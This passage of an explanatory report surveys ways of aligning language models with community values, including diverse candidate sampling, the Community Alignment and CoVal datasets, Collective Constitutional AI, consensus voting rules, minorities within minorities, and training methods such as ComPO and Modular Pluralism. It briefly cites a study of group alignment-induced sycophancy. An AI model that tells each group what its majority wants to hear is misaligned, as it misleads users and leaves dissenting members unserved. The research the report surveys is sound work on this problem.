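On average, only 15 percent of the models' sets of four replies included a traditional one. If all prompts were alike, $p$ would be about 0.04. A developer would need about 23 separate replies to have a 60 percent chance of getting at least one traditional reply, far more than anyone will read and compare.

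Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four replies at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values", a method they call negatively correlated sampling. The model writes each reply after seeing the earlier ones, so it is less likely to repeat itself. The method raised the coverage of traditional values from 15 to 60 percent and of survival values from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither. When GPT-4o was asked about procrastination this way, one reply offered a friendly break and another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

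The diversity of the candidate responses still depends on the model that generates them. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a wide range of generated answers may include positions nobody holds and omit some that people do hold. A community could reduce this risk by writing some of the candidate responses itself, much as participants did in the exploratory study.

To find out how the candidate responses affect training, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), an earlier collection designed to capture disagreement. Its 1,500 participants, who include census-representative samples from Britain and the United States, discussed contested subjects with AI models and rated the replies. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants were varied, but the responses they rated were sampled independently from 21 models.

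The researchers made three versions of the data with different candidates for the same prompts. They trained models towards each end of the two value dimensions. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged replies from a trained Llama 3.3 70B to be more traditional than the original model's, where 50 percent means no change.

| Training method | One model, four separate replies | PRISM's replies from 21 models | One model, four diverse replies |
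|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating preferred replies) | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Direct preference optimization (comparing preferred and rejected replies) | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Group relative policy optimization (reinforcement learning) | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Diverse candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons across both sizes of Llama, all four methods and all four values. In the exception, the smaller model did not learn survival values from examples in its prompt. Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety.

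GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred replies in all three versions and also judged the trained models. This is suitable for testing whether the candidate replies differ enough for a model to learn from, but it does not show that people with traditional values would like the resulting models. Zhang and colleagues are more confident that ordinary candidates fail than that diverse ones succeed, because they tested only two dimensions of values.

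### What the 233,319 comparisons contain

Zhang and colleagues then used diverse candidate replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four replies and continued the conversation with their own messages for a total of two to four turns. In the first turn, three replies came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was the model's default.

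Annotators for Community Alignment explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. One, for example, liked a reply for recognising that children develop at their own pace. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question, whereas PRISM had only one annotator per prompt. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to distinguish a person's settled preferences from a passing choice.

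The annotators are not representative of their countries' populations. They had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. Only 8 percent of the American annotators had no education beyond secondary school. In India, 69 percent of annotators were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers selected subsets totalling 2,215 people that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics. For France and Italy, they had to use immigration status or nationality as a proxy for ethnicity.

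The ready-made prompts that many people answered also leave out much of what a clinic's patients ask, because the researchers told the model that drafted them to avoid physical health, mental health and politics. Annotators could choose their own subjects afterwards, but those prompts were not the ones people answered in common.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cost of recruiting annotators by generating preference data from an existing values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. This covers many more countries, but it assumes that people's survey answers reveal which chatbot replies they would choose. Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this assumption. The dimensions they used explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but barely distinguished between the countries when people chose replies to everyday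 prompts.

### Three ways to combine votes

Better candidates reveal more disagreement, which the developer then has to decide how to handle. Dividing people into demographic groups won't eliminate it. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups of women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and white participants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the groups scored from 0.33 to 0.44.

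Suppose a community votes on rules for its chatbot, and its members fall into two clusters that tend to vote alike, one of 800 people and one of 200. A simple majority count adds up all the votes. An alternative is to multiply the share of each cluster that agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $g$ is a cluster, and GAC stands for group-aware consensus. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any cluster rejects the statement unanimously.

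| Statement | Cluster of 800 | Cluster of 200 | All members | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% agree | 70% agree | 78% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 95% agree | 30% agree | 82% | 0.285 |
| 3 | 20% agree | 95% agree | 35% | 0.19 |

Statement 2 wins the majority count by 820 votes to 780, even though 70 percent of the smaller cluster did not agree with it. The cluster rule ranks statement 1 higher because both clusters can accept it.

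The rule has drawbacks too. Moving a cluster's figure by ten points takes twenty people in the smaller cluster and eighty in the larger one, so each vote in the smaller cluster counts for more. The score also falls as the number of clusters rises. If 85 percent of every cluster agrees, the score is about 0.72 with two clusters and 0.52 with four. Statement 3 fails under both rules. It could be a request that the chatbot consider prayer times when suggesting times to take medicine, which matters a lot to the smaller cluster and very little to the larger one. A rule that favors common ground will tend to drop such requests.

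The developer can preserve disagreement between the clusters by keeping the full distribution of preferences, recording that 20 percent of one cluster and 95 percent of the other want statement 3. The model can then offer the option to those who ask or present both positions. But this only postpones the decision when the model can't do both. If a user describes symptoms without mentioning her family, the developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should suggest telling them.

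Ali and colleagues tested what happens when developers discard disagreement. Models fine-tuned on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than models fine-tuned only on the majority's rating of each reply. This is some evidence that dissenting ratings carry useful information. However, each reply had about three ratings, so the models trained on majority ratings also had far fewer examples. Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from representing the people who disagreed.

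### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used the cluster rule in an early attempt to train a model on principles written by the public. Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare its replies against a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced the company's list with one from the public.

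The researchers first recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company could not match them by race. The researchers also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because people in the pilots had struggled with the task.

Participants then went to Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied the first 21 statements because participants in the pilots had been confused without examples. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass, and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense,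 abuse and requests that training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

Software sorted the participants into two clusters by how they voted, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, equivalent to about 85 percent agreement in both clusters. Statement 1 in the example above would have fallen below it. Agreement was generally high, though, with a median score of 0.70.

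The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more of its principles described what the chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

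The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were. But some replies differed: when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

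Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, so they could only say that the differences were in the expected direction. The following year, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The public also had no vote on what the model should do when two of its principles conflict.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is not strictly true, because a popular statement could lose if one cluster opposed it, but the objection holds for any minority too small or too scattered for the software to detect. If the ten or so participants from a small community voted like their neighbours on most statements and differed on three, the software would have placed them in one of the two large clusters, where their dissent would barely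 have affected the score.

### What public input changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI asked for comments on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. Three of the replies reflected different opinions about the ideal answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

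A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one case, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system had missed.

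OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants had no say in these decisions, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check with them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The same participants had also written and rated criteria for a good reply. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, for 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. Participants rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so the data show which reply people preferred and why. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. To score a model's reply, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This can give a lone participant with strong feelings nearly as much weight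 as a group with moderate ones. For example, a criterion that 16 people rate at 6 counts for 12, while one that a single person writes and rates at 10 counts for 10.

A shorter version of CoVal keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, scores from both versions predicted which of two replies a person would prefer a little over 60 percent of the time. Because the shorter version was almost as accurate, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to keep the minority's criteria. CoVal is a research tool, and Hitzig and colleagues do not report using it to change a model.

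Anthropic's later work gave the public a less direct role than the 2023 experiment had. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers for their contributions and lists several Claude models among its authors. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic presented the results as a baseline for tracking opinion and reported no changes to Claude based on them.

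### Minorities within minorities

One CoVal prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted a neutral reply without moral comment. Others wanted it to point out men's power over women and the drawbacks for wives. In the shorter version, the reply should have a neutral tone and mention gender equality. A developer who deferred to "the community" would still have to decide whether that meant husbands, wives, or everyone in the village.

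Political theorists call this the problem of minorities within minorities. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known argument about it in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* Defenders of special rights for minority cultures held that people need a secure culture to live well. Okin replied that members of a culture have unequal power, especially at home, and that the people who speak for a group are often its older men, so group rights can strengthen these men's control over everyone else.

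Okin cited France, which in the 1980s allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country. When journalists finally interviewed the women, many described polygamy as barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in small French flats. Okin concluded that women, especially younger women, must take part in any negotiation over group rights.

The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other cultures from the outside and paid too little attention to women who find resources for equality in their own religion. This objection is hard to dismiss, because a developer who overrides a community's rules to protect its women, without asking them, also speaks for them. But the objection supports Okin's practical conclusion, since the only way to learn what the women want is to ask them.

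Another answer is to make sure members are free to leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued that the state should let groups govern themselves as long as members can leave. Okin later replied that girls with little schooling who marry young often have no realistic way to leave, and that many would rather change their community than lose it. The safeguard suggested earlier for communities with a veto has the same weakness. Letting members switch to a general model does little for a woman who shares a phone with her husband or does not know that her community's chatbot leaves something out.

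The philosopher Will Kymlicka supported group rights that protect a group against the wider society and opposed those that let a group restrict its own members. For a chatbot, a rule to describe a community's ceremonies accurately would be a protection, while a rule against telling unmarried women about contraception would be a restriction. Okin thought this test missed much of what happens in private. The rule "Encourage patients to involve their family in decisions" applies to everyone equally and formally restricts nobody, but for a young wife like those described in the Peruvian workshops, it could give more power to in-laws who limit her access to care.

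The cluster rule can overlook her too. Suppose the 200 people in the smaller cluster include 50 young women, and statement 1 is the rule about involving the family. If 10 of the young women and 130 of the other 150 people agree, the cluster's figure is 70 percent, as in the table. But only 20 percent of the young women agree, so if the developer counted them as a separate group, the score would fall from 0.56 to about 0.14.

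A developer would see this only by deciding in advance to look for it and recruiting enough young women to measure their views. With 50 respondents, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points. The developer would also have to collect their answers privately, because all 50 might well have agreed if they had voted at a community meeting in front of their fathers and mothers-in-law.

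## Building the community's preferences into a model

A developer who knows what members of a community prefer has five common ways to make a model act on those preferences. They range from adding a sentence to the prompt, which takes almost no effort, to building a separate model for every community. Wu and Bodhwani sort such methods by where the preferences enter the system: in the text the model reads, in the internal numbers that training adjusts, or in a later step that combines several outputs. The choice of method also affects how easily members can find and correct mistakes.

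| Method | What goes in | What changes | What comes out | Data needed | How members can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or persona | A description of the community | The prompt | A reply that follows the description | A few sentences | Rewrite the text |
| Retrieval | Documents by or about the community | The prompt, with new passages for each question | A reply that draws on the passages | A few documents to start with | Edit or delete a document |
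| Fine-tuning | Members' choices between replies | The model's internal numbers | A model with different habits | Usually thousands of choices | Supply new choices and retrain |
| Reward model conditioned on the group | The same choices, with the community's name | A second model that scores replies | Scores for training or selecting replies | Thousands of choices, which communities can pool | Test the scores, then retrain |
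| Separate community models | A collection of each community's writing | One small model per community | Comments that a larger model combines | A large body of text per community | Replace that community's model |

### Instructions and personas

A developer can put a sentence such as "The user is a Catholic patient from Peru" in front of every question. Members of the community can read that sentence and object to it, and a correction takes effect at once. But the model fills in the rest of the description from its training, so a short prompt can lead it to rely on a list of traits that nobody wrote down or can inspect.

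In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether such descriptions bring a model's judgements closer to those of the group described. They used 43,402 ratings from 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. Twenty-three open models rated the same texts, first without a description of a rater and then with one or two details such as gender and race. Without a description, the models agreed most with white and college-educated people. Descriptions of majority groups moved the models' ratings closer to those groups' ratings, while descriptions of minority groups tended to move them further from the ratings of the people described. This movement away was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two details increased it.

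One of the texts was a complaint, with a swear word, about men who make laws about women's bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the prompt described the rater as a woman, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters can't represent women in general, but their answers were much more spread out than the model's.

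The uneven effect appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, which include practically every chatbot, and it appeared in larger models too. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a more elaborate kind of prompting, in which a model writes several perspectives within each demographic group and then combines them with weights. This allows for differences within a group, but the same model still makes up every perspective.

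### Retrieving the community's documents

A retrieval system keeps documents outside the model. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. For the clinic chatbot, these could include local medicine prices, a midwives' group's advice and members' own accounts of telling their families about an illness. Ziems and colleagues mention community knowledge banks as one way to tailor a model. The documents can also record choices. Wu and Bodhwani describe SPICA, a method that gives the model examples of what a group's members preferred on earlier questions.

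Of the five methods, retrieval gives members the most direct control. They can see which passage led to a bad answer and delete it, without an engineer or retraining. Whether the system repeats the trait list depends on what is in the library. If a hospital loaded the library with CultureVision's pages, the chatbot would look up "Chinese" and "Labor, Birth and Aftercare" as staff did, but faster. A library with three members' conflicting accounts of the same decision would be much harder to use as a trait list.

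Even with good documents, however, a model may still give poor answers. In the health test by Varadarajan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 met little more than a third of the checks even when the prompt listed the patient's own norms.

### Training on members' choices

Fine-tuning a model on members' choices can teach it preferences they have never put into words. A widely used method is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains the language model directly on pairs of replies in which someone chose one and rejected the other, without the separate scoring model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

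The community enters as a label. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, simply wrote the community's name in front of each question. With that addition, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid r, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid r, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid r, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid r, x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the community's name, $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the reply a member chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The result gets smaller as the chosen reply becomes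 more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

Because of the label, the same reply can win under one community's name and lose under another's. But the label does nothing to protect disagreement inside the community. Suppose 70 percent of members prefer reply A and 30 percent prefer reply B, and the model was equally likely to give either before training. The formula reaches its minimum when the odds of A over B are

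$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 7 to 3, which matches the members' preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, they are about 4,800 to 1. Developers usually stop training before the odds become that extreme, but training still pushes the model toward almost always following the preference of a moderate majority.

Kumar and colleagues tried the method on 187 Reddit forums about politics, gender, history, science and finance. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it had at least twice as many votes despite appearing later, which gave 1.37 million training pairs. They trained one version of a small model, Llama 2 7B, with forum names and another without. GPT-4 then judged which version's reply would get more votes in the forum, and chose the version trained with names 55 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the theme. When the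 researchers gave that version a random forum's name instead of the right one, its replies won 41 to 48 percent of comparisons against those it wrote with the right name.

Human judges favoured the model with names in 46.5 percent of comparisons and the other in 37.1 percent. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6 to 27.6 percent. These judges were guessing what a forum would like. Only 58 percent used the forum at least occasionally, and newcomers prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each forum's preferences as uniform, and that members who differ from the majority may feel excluded.

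This assumption is even stronger in some training data. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) converts survey answers from 13 demographic groups into preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen reply expresses the group's most common answer and the rejected reply expresses a different one. Each group gets 30 pairs per question, so a model gets the same training signal from a group split 51 to 49 as from one split 95 to 5. The procedure also drops questions on which all the groups being compared have the same most common answer. This makes sense for studying differences between groups, but a community model built this way would learn only where the community's majority differs from other groups' majorities, which is much how a trait list describes a community.

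### Whose feedback, and what to do with disagreement

In 2025, Ali and colleagues showed how much these decisions can change a model. They used their participants' ratings of 1,761 replies to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time.

To test whether it matters whose feedback is used, the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on white rather than Black participants' ratings, raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points. These effects were small but consistent across the seven models. However, conservatives and Black participants had rated the original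 replies as more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants had, respectively, so they had a different standard, which GPT-4o-mini's scores did not reflect. The results therefore don't show that these two groups trained worse models, and nobody asked Black participants which of the finished models they preferred.

Ali and colleagues tried three ways of handling disagreement besides training on every rating or only on the majority's. The table shows how much toxicity fell with each of the five.

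| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating of each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last method did badly at least partly because it had too little data, since raters disagreed on 85 percent of the replies. A shortage of examples can't easily explain the gap between majority ratings and averages, because both methods leave at most one rating per reply. If one person out of three finds a reply very toxic, that rating still raises the average, but a majority vote discards it. Averaging doesn't preserve the disagreement either, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Capturing the strength of people's reactions may therefore have helped more than preserving distinct minority views.

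Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their comparison of voting methods supports this for toxicity, but their comparison of groups complicates it. If training on women's ratings alone produces a less toxic model than training on men's, adding men's ratings makes the feedback more inclusive but may make the model more toxic. The researchers also found that direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.243 when that was the only goal, but by 0.159 when the training data also covered emotional awareness. Group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method they tried, reduced it by only 0.020 on the same combined data.

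### Cultural training data without a community

Members' choices are expensive to collect, so some researchers use models to write the data. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) started with about 30,000 existing prompts and used one model to sort them into categories that UNESCO uses for cultural statistics. A second model wrote extra prompts for categories that had few. GPT-4.1 then wrote up to three replies to each prompt, and another model accepted only those it rated helpful, harmless and honest. If none passed, the checking model wrote an explanation and GPT-4.1 tried again, up to twice. This produced 1,500 examples, all in English, for training and testing.

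No community took part. Three graduate researchers aged 20 to 25 checked the categories of 100 prompts. More than half of the examples fall into two overlapping categories of festivals and markets, while opera and musical instruments have one example each. One sample question is whether to serve alcohol at all family gatherings, and the model reply is that practices vary and hosts should consider everyone's preferences. That reply is polite and probably true, but it would be the same for every community, so a host learns nothing from it about her own.

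Kashyap and colleagues also used the dataset to compare existing models. CulturePark, which earlier researchers had fine-tuned on cultural material, made at least one cultural error in 36.4 percent of its answers, compared with 54.9 percent for the general model Qwen3-8B. Stereotypes appeared in 10.9 percent of CulturePark's answers and 19.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's. CulturePark treated a varied culture as uniform in 15.8 percent of its answers, compared with 23.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. Cultural fine-tuning seems to reduce stereotyping, though the models may differ in other ways. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not fully capture variety within a culture or norms that its members dispute.

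### Matching survey answers and what carries over

A developer can teach a model how often people give each answer, instead of which reply they prefer. No survey covers everything users will ask, so this is useful only if the match extends to new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Jo compared the model's answers with people's using a distance that grows with the share of answers that are misplaced on the response scale and with how far they are misplaced.

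Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Adjusting only the randomness of the model's choices reduced it to 0.17. Jo also trained on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or the environment, and tested on the others, and nearly every combination improved. Training on politics helped especially with questions about trust in institutions, which suggests that the match carries over best between topics on which people's opinions are related.

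The improvement did not carry over to conversation. The model had learned to choose among lettered options in the right proportions, but when Jo asked it open questions, such as ones about the death penalty, its answers were no different from before. It also did worse on a test of general knowledge. In another experiment, Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something that people read." That model did better on general knowledge but started telling jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its stories unfinished. The side effects may be different in larger models. But showing that a model matches a community's survey answers does not show that it will give the community different advice.

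### Scoring replies for each community

A reward model conditioned on the group keeps the preferences in a separate scoring model. It reads the community's name, a question and a reply, and produces a number. If $f$ is that number, training increases

$$\sigma\big(f(r, x, y_w) - f(r, x, y_l)\big)$$

so that the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one under that community's name. The developer can use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several replies. Members can examine the scorer by giving it pairs of replies and checking which it ranks higher, which is easier than judging a chatbot from long conversations.

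In the Reddit data, Kumar and colleagues found that adding the forum's name raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only slightly, from 63.4 to 64.2 percent for politics, from 63.3 to 64.5 for gender and from 66.1 to 66.2 for science. A name also gives little information about a community, and the scorer can only associate it with the majority's taste. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that learns what users have in common and then adapts to an individual from a few examples. A small community could benefit because it would not have to supply all the training data itself, but much of what the scorer learned would come from other people.

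### Modular Pluralism

The best-known attempt to give communities their own models is from 2024. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on news and Reddit posts from the American left, centre and right. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question, and a larger model, such as ChatGPT, uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all to show a range of views, or choose the one that best fits a requested perspective. To match a population, it answers once with each comment in view, and the system averages the resulting probabilities:

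$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distribution of answers the larger model gives when given community $i$'s comment, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population, such as the proportion of registered Democrats.

On average, the system covered about 68 percent more of the relevant values than its alternatives. When Feng and colleagues compared its answers with national surveys, the match improved by 25.8 percent for the United States but only 9.3 percent for Nigeria, as one would expect from American training text. They then added a model trained on descriptions of African culture, which reduced the remaining distance from the survey results by a further 6.7 percent for Nigeria and Kenya without affecting the results for unrelated countries. An Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 percent. These results show how easily a missing group can be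 added to a modular system. But a single model for all of Africa is a cruder description than most of the trait lists that nurses learned.

Jo objects that the system assumes each community model represents its population well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. The training text makes it doubtful, because many left-leaning people neither write for left-leaning newspapers nor post on Reddit. If the community models are wrong, combining them according to correct population shares will not remove their errors.

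The weights also raise problems. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when every model counts equally, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence, even though nobody's opinion has changed. If there were six models before the split, its share would rise from a sixth to two-sevenths. No choice of weights can give influence to a community that has no model.

### Whether a community should have its own model

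A separate model suits community ownership because members can question it on its own, correct it without affecting anyone else, and keep the version they approved when the larger model changes. They can also attach it to a commercial chatbot whose inner workings they can't access. But the larger model still writes the final answer, so a community could own its model completely and still find its view missing from what users read. In Feng and colleagues' tests, only about half of the community models' comments showed up at all in the final answers, and a third of the sentences in those answers contained material that none of the community models had supplied.

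Separate models may also isolate groups from one another. Kumar and colleagues warn that training towards a community's norms can create echo chambers and pass on that community's stereotypes of outsiders. This risk is greater when the system chooses a single community's comment than when it summarizes all the comments, because a summary exposes users to other communities' views. Someone also has to decide which model a user gets, and a person who belongs to two communities may not want to pick one. Feng and colleagues add that hateful groups could ask for models too, so whoever runs the system needs grounds for refusing them.

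The cost per member is highest for small communities. Feng and colleagues argue that running a few 7-billion-parameter models adds little to the expense of a system many times larger. That is true for a company that already pays for the large system, but less so for a language council that must fund everything itself. Data are a bigger obstacle. The Reddit forums supplied an average of over 7,000 training pairs each, while thirty elders who each compared fifty pairs of replies would produce only 1,500. Those pairs would teach the model little if the replies in each were nearly alike. For such a community, a shared model that retrieves a few hundred pages of members' own writing is probably the better choice, because members can correct a page as soon as they find a mistake.

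## Responding to one person: asking, inferring and conflicts of norms

A model built for a community still answers one member at a time, and that member may not want what the majority wants. In healthcare, the main alternative to predicting what a person wants is to ask them.

### Asking patients what they think is wrong

An explanatory model is a person's own account of what an illness is, what caused it and how it will progress. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, turned the idea into an interview that many American medical schools adopted. The clinician asks what the patient calls the problem, what they believe caused it, how serious it is and how they expect it to progress. The clinician also asks what the problem does inside the body, how it affects body and mind, and what the patient most fears about the condition and the treatment.

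Kleinman and Benson point out that the clinician asks about the person rather than the group, so the question is "What do you call this problem?" and not "What do Mexicans call this problem?" Miss Lin, the Chinese student who left treatment over the name of her diagnosis, already had a name for her problem. She might have stayed if her psychiatrist had asked for it at the first appointment.

Kleinman and Benson included these questions in a longer procedure, which revises the "cultural formulation" in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It has six steps:

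1. Ask about ethnic identity and whether it matters to this patient. It may be central to one person's sense of self and unimportant to another's.
2. Find out what is at stake for the patient and the family, such as a relationship, money, a religious commitment or life itself.
3. Use the explanatory-model questions to reconstruct the patient's own story of the illness.
4. Consider the stresses and supports in the patient's life. This step would have revealed the night shifts of the bus driver whose clinicians blamed Mexican beliefs.
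5. Examine how culture affects the relationship between clinician and patient, including medicine's own habits, such as stereotyping and the overuse of advanced technology.
6. Ask whether this attention to culture is helping in the present case, and what harm it might do.

Kleinman and Benson suggest that clinicians who have time for only one question ask patients what matters most to them in their illness and its treatment.

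They had often seen clinicians and students misuse the method by treating its questions as another checklist. These clinicians and students took a patient's explanatory model as a measurement, like a blood pressure reading, and used it to end the conversation instead of starting one.

The sixth step exists because asking also has side effects. A patient who came about a rash may find questions about her ethnicity intrusive, especially if she suspects the doctor doesn't ask white patients about theirs. Asking everyone the same questions would reduce this problem, and it fits Kleinman and Benson's view that clinicians and majority patients have cultures too.

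### The Cultural Formulation Interview

In 2013 the manual's fifth edition, DSM-5, turned the cultural formulation into a script called the Cultural Formulation Interview. Its 16 questions cover how the patient defines the problem, what they think caused it, who supports them, how they have coped and sought help before, and what help they want now.

The association had tested a 14-question draft in 2011 and 2012 with 318 psychiatric outpatients and 75 clinicians in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States. After two hours of training, clinicians added the interview to an ordinary first assessment. *Culture hidden in plain sight* explains the three things the trial measured: feasibility (whether the interview works in routine care), acceptability (whether patients and clinicians find it appropriate) and clinical utility (whether it produces useful information). Patients'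 average ratings were between 1.26 and 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2. Clinicians' averages were lower, at 0.98 for acceptability, 0.93 for utility and 0.75 for feasibility. The interview took about 23 minutes of an average 54-minute assessment, though clinicians found it more feasible with practice.

These ratings are poor evidence on whether the questions are intrusive. The patients' questionnaire asked whether the questions "were too personal", but the researchers left that item out of the acceptability score because its answers did not fit with the rest. They had a technical reason for this, since negatively worded items often cause trouble in cross-cultural surveys. The trial also excluded patients who would have needed an interpreter, and it had no comparison group.

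A later trial, *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice* (Wallin, Galanti and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned new patients in a Stockholm suburb, of whom 256 took part, to the usual assessment or to the same assessment with the interview added. Clinicians diagnosed depression in 33.6 percent of patients who had the interview and 27.9 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider among patients whose first language was not Swedish (42.1 versus 26.1 percent), but there were too few of them to rule out chance. The interview also did not reduce the number of patients still without a definite diagnosis. Even if it did lead to more depression diagnoses, clinicians could have been recognising illness they would otherwise have missed, or diagnosing it too readily. The trial did not measure whether patients got better.

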